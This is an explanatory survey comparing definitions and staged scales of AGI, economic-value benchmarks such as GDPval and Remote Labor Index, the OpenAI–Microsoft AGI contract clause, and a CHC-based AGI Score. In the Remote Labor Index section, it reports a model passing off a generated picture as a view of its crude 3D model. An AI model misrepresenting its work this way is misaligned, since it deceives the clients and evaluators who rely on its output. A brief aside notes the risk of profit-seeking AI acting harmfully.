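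Legg would test for minimal AGI in two phases. Testers first give the system a suite of perhaps thousands of tasks on which they know how people typically perform, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and may inspect the system's inner workings. If the team finds no such task, Legg would accept that the system is an AGI for most practical purposes.

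"Levels of AGI" proposes a similar search for failures but allows a system to fail some tasks. Legg's rule allows no failures, which makes minimal AGI harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tasks, and 99 in 100 people can do each one. If people's failures were independent, only about 4 people in 100,000 would pass the whole suite (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004). People's failures tend to cluster, so the real number would be higher, but many otherwise typical people would still fail something, and a minimal AGI would have to be more consistent than they are.

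"Levels of AGI" matches an earlier version of Legg's definition to Competent AGI, but a system can meet either threshold without meeting the other. Suppose a system equals the median skilled adult on 95 tasks out of 100 but can't learn a new card game. It is a Competent AGI if "most tasks" means 90%, but it isn't a minimal AGI, because people can typically learn a card game. A second system can do everything a typical person can but can't translate Portuguese, interpret an X-ray or draft a contract. It could be a minimal AGI, since typical people can't do those things either. It isn't a Competent AGI if enough of the benchmark consists of such specialist tasks, because that level compares the system with adults who have the skill.

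*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, has the same problem. It sets AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI. But it describes that level as the median performance of today's humans rather than of skilled adults, which makes it easier to reach for any skill that most people lack.

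The difference may not matter much for the report, which is mainly about what comes after AGI. It treats intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI only need to be far apart. It bases this on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks.

Genewein and colleagues set ASI much higher than the top level in Levels of AGI, which requires a system to outperform every individual. Their ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The ASI must reliably do better than this group, and perhaps ten times faster. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building their own ASI to solve the problem. A system that works at expert level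 in all areas would therefore fall between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they don't give it a separate stage.

### Stages based on what people hand over

Several other schemes focus less on human percentiles and more on how much work people can leave to the system. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin et al., 2024) divides AGI into Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate levels. An Embryonic AGI matches or beats people on specific benchmark tasks and can assist them in some fields. A Superhuman AGI can fully replace people in real-world tasks, working without human intervention and more accurately, quickly and reliably than they do. An Ultimate AGI no longer needs people to develop it, because it can improve itself in pursuit of a goal, even a vague one. Feng and colleagues call this last level idealised and possibly unattainable.

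They illustrate the levels with personal assistants. At the first level, a coding assistant gives suggestions that the user has to check carefully, often over several attempts. At the second, the assistant also writes tests and supervises the release of the finished program. At the third, a single assistant coordinates several second-level assistants and needs only a very general instruction.

Feng and colleagues also provide a checklist of 17 criteria. An Embryonic AGI meets three of them: it surpasses people in specific domains, runs quickly and stably, and follows instructions accurately. A Superhuman AGI meets ten, including transferring knowledge between domains, adapting to new situations with little help and making its own tools. An Ultimate AGI meets all 17. The criteria cover efficiency and alignment with human wishes as well as ability, so a highly capable system that couldn't follow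 its user's preferences would stay at the first level. Levels of AGI would rate the same system on its ability alone.

The checklist and the written definitions don't fully agree. Feng and colleagues write that Superhuman systems might be creative and can make complex decisions, but their checklist lists both abilities only under Ultimate AGI. They also give Go as an example of a specialised domain where AI has already reached the second level, but a program that only plays Go doesn't carry knowledge across domains, one of the criteria for that level. Levels of AGI classifies the same program as narrow AI, however well it plays.

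Forrester's *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?* divides AGI into stages by the jobs a company could delegate to it. Forrester, which advises businesses on technology, defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Competent AGI, the first stage, works within one domain under supervision, carries out tasks lasting several days, and criticises and improves its own work. Independent AGI covers related domains with minimal oversight, negotiates priorities and builds systems big enough for a whole department. Strategic AGI manages long projects across several domains, develops new knowledge and may found businesses. Superintelligent AGI would surpass people in most intellectual activities, but Forrester regards this stage as pure speculation and advises its clients not to focus on it.

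Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes the first stage, competent AGI, in more detail. A competent AGI combines existing tools into more complex ones, recognises gaps in its own knowledge, though it can't reliably fill them, and asks questions to clarify what the user wants. These criteria are easier to observe than "human-level intelligence", but they don't fit Forrester's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to act autonomously across domains. A competent AGI works in one domain under close supervision. The first stage is therefore a step towards AGI as Forrester defines it, much as Emerging AGI is in Levels of AGI.

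OpenAI's scheme became public in July 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reported that the company had presented five levels to its staff and planned to share them with investors. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from an internal document:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving.
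3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that a Reasoner should solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Quartz reported that an Agent could act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI's leaders reportedly told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

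The levels are loosely defined. Goldman points out that the term AGI doesn't appear on the list, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would announce AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or some later level. Level 4 is especially vague, because "aid in invention" could mean tidying an inventor's notes or finding a new drug. Axios doubts that "human-level problem solving" is any easier to specify than AGI itself. None of the five definitions includes a test or a required success rate.

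Most AGI schemes leave out physical work, so robots need a different set of stages. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, propose five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. A Level 1 robot reliably does a single task, such as grasping objects, even in unfamiliar surroundings. A Level 2 robot can break an instruction into simpler actions, such as grasping something and then cutting it. A Level 3 robot handles very different kinds of task and reacts to changes as they happen, but it is unreliable at entirely new tasks. A Level 4 robot can do many entirely new tasks, and a Level 5 robot meets a wide range of everyday human needs with humanlike social understanding. Wang and Sun placed the robots of 2025 between Levels 1 and 2. Some could grasp objects in many settings, but they could not yet move freely between different kinds of task.

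### Where the first stages sit

The table puts these schemes next to Levels of AGI. "Breadth" in the last column is what that framework calls generality.

| Scheme | First stage | Higher stages | Reference group | What changes between stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Emerging: at least matches unskilled people over a wide range of tasks | Competent, Expert, Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso), Superhuman | Unskilled people, then skilled adults, then all humans | Performance |
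| Legg | Minimal AGI: does the cognitive tasks people typically do | Full AGI, ASI | Typical people, then the most exceptional | Performance and breadth |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI: roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks | ASI | The median person, then large groups of experts | Performance and breadth |
| Feng and colleagues | Embryonic: matches or beats people on specific benchmark tasks | Superhuman, Ultimate | "Humans", not specified further | Autonomy, then self-directed learning |
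| OpenAI (2024) | Chatbots: hold a conversation | Reasoners, Agents, Innovators, Organizations | A person with a doctorate at Level 2, an organisation at Level 5 | The kind of work, with more autonomy from Level 3 |
| Forrester | Competent: multi-day tasks in one domain under supervision | Independent, Strategic, Superintelligent | None until the last stage, then humans in general | Breadth and autonomy |
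| Wang and Sun | Level 1: one physical task | Levels 2 to 5 | Human-level proficiency as the final goal | Breadth, speed of response and humanlike cognition |

The first stage is much harder to reach on some scales than on others, as the ratings of systems from 2023 to 2025 show. "Levels of AGI" rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 as an example of Embryonic AGI, and OpenAI considered itself at Level 1 of its own scale in July 2024. By December 2025 AI systems had improved a great deal, yet Legg said that none was a minimal AGI. He said they could speak around 150 languages and knew things about the small New Zealand town where he grew up, but were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. He said they also had trouble with simple visual questions, such as which of two cars is bigger when one is further away, or how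 many lines meet at a point in a diagram.

Someone who said in 2025 that AI had reached "the first stage of AGI" was therefore right under the first three schemes and wrong under Legg's. People could agree on every test result and still disagree about this claim, because an Emerging AGI can do worse than unskilled people on some tasks, while a minimal AGI must be able to do every ordinary task.

Some first stages don't require a general system. An AI programmer that works for three days at a time under supervision and corrects its own mistakes would meet Forrester's main criteria for competent AGI, even if it could do nothing except write software. Levels of AGI would classify it as narrow however well it performed, and Legg would find a failure within minutes. The word "competent" adds to the confusion, because Levels of AGI uses it to mean matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive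 tasks. Forrester was using its own, much less demanding definition when it wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a competent AGI.

The higher stages are also hard to compare without each scheme's criteria, because the same name can refer to different levels. "Superhuman" is the top level in Levels of AGI and requires a system to outperform everyone. Feng and colleagues use it for their middle level, which mostly concerns whether a system can replace people at work.

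### Whether progress follows the order

A scale of stages can separate a simple chatbot from a system that lacks only one ability needed for AGI, and show what is still missing, while a yes-or-no definition puts both in the same category. Stages also let a company or a regulator prepare for the next one without first settling what AGI is. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had stopped treating AGI as a single dramatic moment and had come to see it as a gradual progression.

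*Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's Human Level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI's levels are separate applications or paths with no fixed order, although numbering them implies that a system reaches Level 3 before Level 4. Plenty of people work independently without being able to reason like someone with a doctorate, and grocery stores, taxi companies and factories often run well without employing anyone who has one. An AI could likewise do the work of an organisation (Level 5) without inventing anything (Level 4). The post also argues that an AI able to run an organisation might already count as a superintelligence, although OpenAI reportedly presented the scale as one of human-level AI.

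This objection applies to some schemes more than others. Full AGI includes everything minimal AGI can do, so any system that has reached full AGI has also reached minimal AGI. Likewise, anyone at the 90th percentile is also above the 50th, and each level of Feng and colleagues' checklist keeps all the criteria of the one before. OpenAI's definitions aren't cumulative. A program that only suggests new molecules could count as "AI that can aid in invention" without being able to take actions for several days.

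In a cumulative scheme, a system earns its ratings in a fixed order, but it can gain the separate abilities in any order. A system might prove a new theorem, which belongs to full AGI, years before it can count the lines in a diagram, which minimal AGI requires. Its rating would stay below minimal AGI during those years, so anyone who looked only at the rating would miss an important ability. Genewein and colleagues similarly predict that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

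Recent results suggest that systems can show abilities from Level 4 while they are still unreliable at Level 3. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By any ordinary reading, AI that does this can aid in invention. Yet agents still need a lot of help with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours done by the company's agents. The tasks came from OpenAI's own researchers, so the figure may not apply to other work.

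Legg accepts that one number can't describe such uneven systems. He says people need to know where a system is very capable and where it is fragile, or they will misjudge its uses and risks. A stage is still a useful summary, particularly in a cumulative scheme, but it needs a list of the system's strengths and weaknesses beside it. OpenAI's five levels work better as five questions answered separately.

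### OpenAI's newer milestones

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the five levels, which were provisional from the beginning. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. Later that month, the company called them "a work in progress" on X and promised to share more soon, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024).

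By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting its progress differently. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" and did not mention the five levels. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next milestone is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first set the deadlines for both the intern and the researcher in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

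The intern combines parts of two of the old levels. It takes actions, like an Agent, and contributes to research, like an Innovator, but only in one field and with people in charge of the priorities. The 2024 description of an Agent, as Quartz reported it, was based on how long the system acts for its user, whereas the intern's definition is based on how long the task would take a person. An agent that works ten times as fast as a researcher could finish a three-day task in a few hours, so it might qualify as an intern without working for days.

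The new milestone is easier to check than "systems that can take actions" because it names a field, a length of task and a form of supervision. It still lacks a required success rate, and OpenAI judged for itself that it had reached the goal. The data it published are also hard to interpret. In mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek cautions that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The finding that more than half of successful tasks needed intervention covers tasks of up to eight hours, well short of the few days in the definition.

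The milestone for 2028 is less precise. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision, but gives no task length. Neither milestone requires as much breadth as most definitions of AGI. A system could reach both and still fail Legg's test if it couldn't judge which of two cars is bigger.

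## Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...”. The definition is part of the sentence that states OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It avoids arguments about the nature of intelligence and refers to economically valuable work, which governments already count. But it doesn't specify a unit of work, a year or a method of comparison.

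Most of the words in this definition need interpretation. "Highly autonomous" excludes a spreadsheet, but it is unclear whether it includes a programming agent whose work a manager checks once a day. "Systems" is plural, so a collection of specialised machines might qualify even if none of them is general. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation program that does slightly worse work than a translator for a hundredth of the fee outperforms the translator on cost but not on quality.

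“Most economically valuable work” is also ambiguous. It usually means more than half of all work that has economic value, but it could mean the work with the highest value. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, use roughly the second meaning to choose tasks for their benchmark, although they don't present it as a test of the charter. They expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced AI pays off best, so they think it is a mistake to base a benchmark on shares of GDP or lists of occupations. They include chip design and quantitative trading and leave out government, real estate and insurance. A system could master every field in the benchmark without being able to do most people's jobs.

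### What “most” counts

The usual reading still doesn't specify what to add up. For example, a town might have 100 workers who each work 40 hours a week, and an AI system that does some of their tasks better than they do.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Kinds of task | Kinds the system does better | Weekly hours those kinds take each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 60 | $20 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
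| Accountants | 25 | $60 | 10 | 9 | 36 |
| Programmers | 15 | $80 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The system passes by kinds of task, because it does 20 of the 25 (80%) better. It also passes by wages, because those tasks account for $106,800 of the $156,000 weekly wage bill (68%). It fails by hours, because they take up only 1,740 of the town's 4,000 weekly hours (43.5%). It fails badly by whole jobs, because only the programmers' jobs, 15% of the total, consist entirely of tasks it does better.

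The charter doesn't mention physical work, and whether that work counts makes a large difference here. Suppose the care workers spend their other 36 hours lifting, washing and feeding people. If those hours are excluded, the system does better than people in 1,740 of the remaining 1,840 hours, or 95%. But it would fail a test that counted jobs instead of hours, even with the care workers left out, because it can do only 15 of the other 40 jobs. It can't do the accountants' jobs, since each includes one task that it does worse, such as calming a client who is about to be audited.

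One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. It acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

The year matters because AI can change the economy that the definition refers to. Suppose the town's system goes on sale and competition from it pushes the pay of accountants and programmers down to $20 an hour. Every hour of work now pays the same, so the system's share of wages falls from 68% to 43.5%. It no longer qualifies as AGI by the wage count, although it is as capable as before.

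Fixing the year would prevent this, but the list of work would go out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew. Clients wanted new combinations of skills and set larger budgets for AI-related projects. A definition tied to the economy of 2018, when OpenAI published the charter, would miss much of this work.

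### Nilsson's and Suleyman's tests

In his 2005 essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which AI passes when it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. This test is easier than the charter's because machines don't have to outperform people, although they do have to handle whole jobs, including the awkward parts, which makes it harder in that respect.

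Engineers could in principle pass Nilsson's test by building a separate machine for every job. Nilsson argued against this approach and wanted a general system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. A score on his test is therefore weak evidence of generality unless the tester also knows how many systems produced it and how they acquired their skills.

Suleyman's 2023 test requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by selling on a retail website. This single open-ended assignment replaces the list of jobs. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

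This test requires many skills, and the result is easy to read from a bank balance. But the result depends heavily on luck. A program that did nothing but gamble its $100,000 at fair odds would have a 10% chance of reaching $1 million. Requiring the program to sell products reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a mediocre product sometimes becomes a craze. Many competent people would also fail to make a tenfold return in a few months. Morris and colleagues also warn that an AI aiming only at profit may pursue it in harmful ways.

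One Useful Thing describes an easier version of the assignment. Its author told Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about park and water projects before the projects go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. This is much of the work of starting a business, but to pass either version of the test, the business also needs paying customers.

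### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a definition of AGI affected how much money OpenAI owed Microsoft, its largest commercial partner. Under the early terms of the partnership, Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. In December 2024, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

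A profit threshold is more precise than the charter's definition but is a less direct measure of ability. A chatbot with enough subscribers could eventually make $100 billion in profit without being able to do most jobs, and a far more capable system might never make a profit if a rival gave away something equally good.

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft to lose, which was a good reason to give the decision to outsiders. Edwards (2025)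 reported that the deal valued Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion, so Microsoft would also have benefited as an owner from OpenAI's success.

In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, also quoted by Willison, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a cap, and “independent of OpenAI's technology progress”. Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes this phrase to mean that the AGI condition is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies may now receive one too. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

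Unless the companies have amended the contract since April, these terms still apply, and a declaration of AGI would not end OpenAI's payments. Both companies say the new terms are more predictable, which is plausible because nobody could have known in advance when a panel would approve a declaration of AGI.

### Measuring AI on paid work

OpenAI has also tried to measure economic value directly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, but only those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the benchmark's 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task takes an expert seven hours on average.

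For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with an expert's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the Grok model occasionally mentioned its name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original test. The judges rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

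Ties count in the AI's favour, so an AI equal to the experts would score above 50%. For example, if it tied with them on 10% of tasks and won half of the rest, it would score 55%. The judges agreed with one another in only 71% of cases, so small differences between models mean little.

Scores have risen since then. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its GPT-5.2 model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. By November 2026 the company was using GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the new version. The report gives no absolute score, and the gain can't be added to GPT-5.2's result because the two versions use different tasks.

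The other benchmark is stricter because it measures whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the original brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects include architecture, animation and game development, and the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

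The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Fable 5, but the official leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also lists 15.8%.

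Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from better test conditions rather than better models. Scale AI says the original spending limit was $30 per project. The limit for the July tests was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, professional software and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. These conditions are still a fair way to find out what a model can do.

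The choice of unit also matters in the original results, not just in the invented town. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the total $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more in total ($1,180 against $858), so the ranking of the two models depends on whether projects or dollars are counted.

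Human judges make this kind of test slow and expensive, and AI judges are not yet a good substitute. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average score for four earlier models matched that of human judges. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human judges. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a real view of its crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in design software, which current AI systems are poor at using.

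GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both benchmarks in 2025, and each completed less than 3% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The best model on GDPval scored close to 50%. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval covers kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and web search, while Remote Labor Index projects run from the brief to the finished product. GDPval also gives the AI all the context it needs in advance. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context.

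Neither benchmark covers enough work to show that a system meets the charter's definition. Both exclude physical work and projects that require talking to a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply the automation of whole professions.

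Researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to test models on something closer to a whole job by using their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and required them to find the context themselves. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including the successors of both, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One organisation is a small sample, but the results show how a system can do most of a task and still not produce work an employer can use.

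### Whether paid work is the right measure

A system may be able to do a job long before anyone uses it for that job. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change. Such delays are a problem for definitions based on revenue or employment, but much less so for definitions based on tests of ability, which fit DeepMind's principle of judging potential rather than deployment. Work whose value depends on a human doing it remains a difficulty. A witness to a will has to be a person whom a court can question, so under current law no improvement in AI would let a machine outperform people at that job.

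Definitions based on paid work leave out much intelligent activity because nobody pays for it. Looking after an elderly parent at home takes the same skills as a care worker's job, but only the care worker's skills would count. Morris and colleagues raise a similar objection about artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They concede that markets reward both indirectly, for example through book sales or a chief executive's success, but doubt that prices capture everything intelligence includes.

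In 1800, most Americans worked on farms. Modern machines plough, sow and harvest far better than those workers could, so a careless version of the test that used 1800 as its base year would count farm machinery as AGI. The word “autonomous” excludes an ordinary tractor, which needs a driver, but not a fleet of self-driving ones. However, the fleet can't learn the jobs that people moved to after they left the farms.

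Mazeika and colleagues make the same point about the electronic calculator, which replaced the people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs they retrained for. They expect AI to be different, arguing that a system able to do all current remote work, without having merely been fitted to the test projects, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they appeared. A careful version of the charter's definition would test this by giving a single system jobs that did not exist when its developers trained it.

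Despite these problems, paid work tracks many of the consequences people care about. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply than people can, wages, tax revenue and the balance of power between workers and employers may all change, whether or not the AI is intelligent in a psychologist's sense. Payment is also evidence that a task matters to someone, and many exam questions lack such evidence. An animator who wants to know whether AI threatens her living would learn more from the share of AI-produced animation projects that clients would accept than from a model's score on a reasoning test.

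## Scoring AI against human cognitive abilities

A client's rejection of an AI system's house drawings doesn't show which ability the system lacked. The system may have misread the brief, lost track of an instruction or failed to picture the house in three dimensions. Psychologists have spent more than a century distinguishing such abilities in people, and some AI researchers now use their methods to define AGI.

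*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals “the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult”. Versatility is the breadth of a system's abilities, and proficiency is their depth. The paper uses this definition to give systems an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI.

The definition leaves out economic value on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone can earn billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also note that some dangerous systems, such as an AI able to run complex cyberattacks on power grids, could arrive before AGI, so a low AGI Score doesn't show that a system is safe.

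### The ten domains

The abilities in the score come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory relies on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose people with large vocabularies usually do well on history quizzes too, but are only slightly better than average at rotating shapes in their heads. Factor analysis would then group vocabulary and history under one ability and put shape rotation under another. Psychologists used a century of such studies to build a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom.

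Hendrycks and colleagues consider CHC the best-supported model of human intelligence, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors. The paper cites published criticism of CHC but doesn't answer it.

The authors adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 of the 100 points. They then tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The table gives the share of each domain's points that each model earned.

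| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what others know | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 20% | 40% |
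| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

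GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. At least 12 of those points came from tasks with images or sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 couldn't process. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which tests whether a system can learn something new, such as a person's name or a cipher, and use it in a later session after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences. They failed because their stored information doesn't change after training and each session starts afresh.

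Developers can partly hide this gap with a long context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A programming assistant with a large enough window can reread a whole project every time someone asks it a question. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They count web search as another contortion because it makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

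In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models. The 57% score is for a model released in August 2025, so it doesn't measure the systems of late 2026. A dashboard described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* tracks the industry's progress towards AGI and other goals, such as full self-driving.

### How test results become points

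Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and name existing benchmarks instead of supplying a fixed exam. Many of the tests they name have a pass mark. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time.

| Ability | Points | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | Score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems |
| Science | 2 | Get the top grade in US Advanced Placement exams in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology |
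| Induction | 4 | Solve pattern puzzles in words and in pictures. Each version earns 1 point from the 50th human percentile and 2 from the 90th |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Score above 80% on each of five benchmarks |
| Avoiding invented facts | 4 | Give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, without web search |
| Story recall | 1 | Answer questions about a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences |

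Pass marks hide some progress. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which shares a co-author with the definition, reports results on part of SPACE, one of the five visual-reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 43.8%, and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. Both scores are below the 80% pass mark, so the 27-point gain would add nothing to the AGI Score. A later model that reached 81% on all five benchmarks would get both points at once, even though people averaged 88.9% on the same part of SPACE.

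The standard for a "well-educated adult" also varies from test to test. The top grade in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of those who take it. Full marks for induction require performance at the 90th percentile of a human population, while the speed tests require only that a system match the average educated adult. To get full marks in mathematics, a system must be able to do multivariable calculus, which many educated adults have forgotten or never learned. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough to reach it.

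The paper reports results for two models and no people, so a reader can't tell whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%. Burnell and colleagues criticize this definition and similar efforts for lacking human comparisons and not covering the full breadth of human cognition. Testing a few hundred adults would show how far the pass marks are from the scores of ordinary educated adults, and whether people who do well at their jobs and studies still fail some of the tests.

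### Combining ten scores into one

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain the same weight because they wanted to reward breadth and don't know which abilities matter most in AI. People who are good at unfamiliar puzzles tend to do well on many other tests, but the researchers doubt that this has to hold for machines. They accept that other weights would also be reasonable.

The choice of weights greatly affects the score. GPT-5 would score 74% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and 48.5% if they counted for 5% each, with the other seven domains sharing the remainder equally in both cases.

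Equal weighting also makes the total score depend on how abilities are divided into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory is worth 30 points and on-the-spot reasoning only 10. Within the domains, planning is worth 1 point, the same as a group of letter tasks that includes counting the r's in "raspberry".

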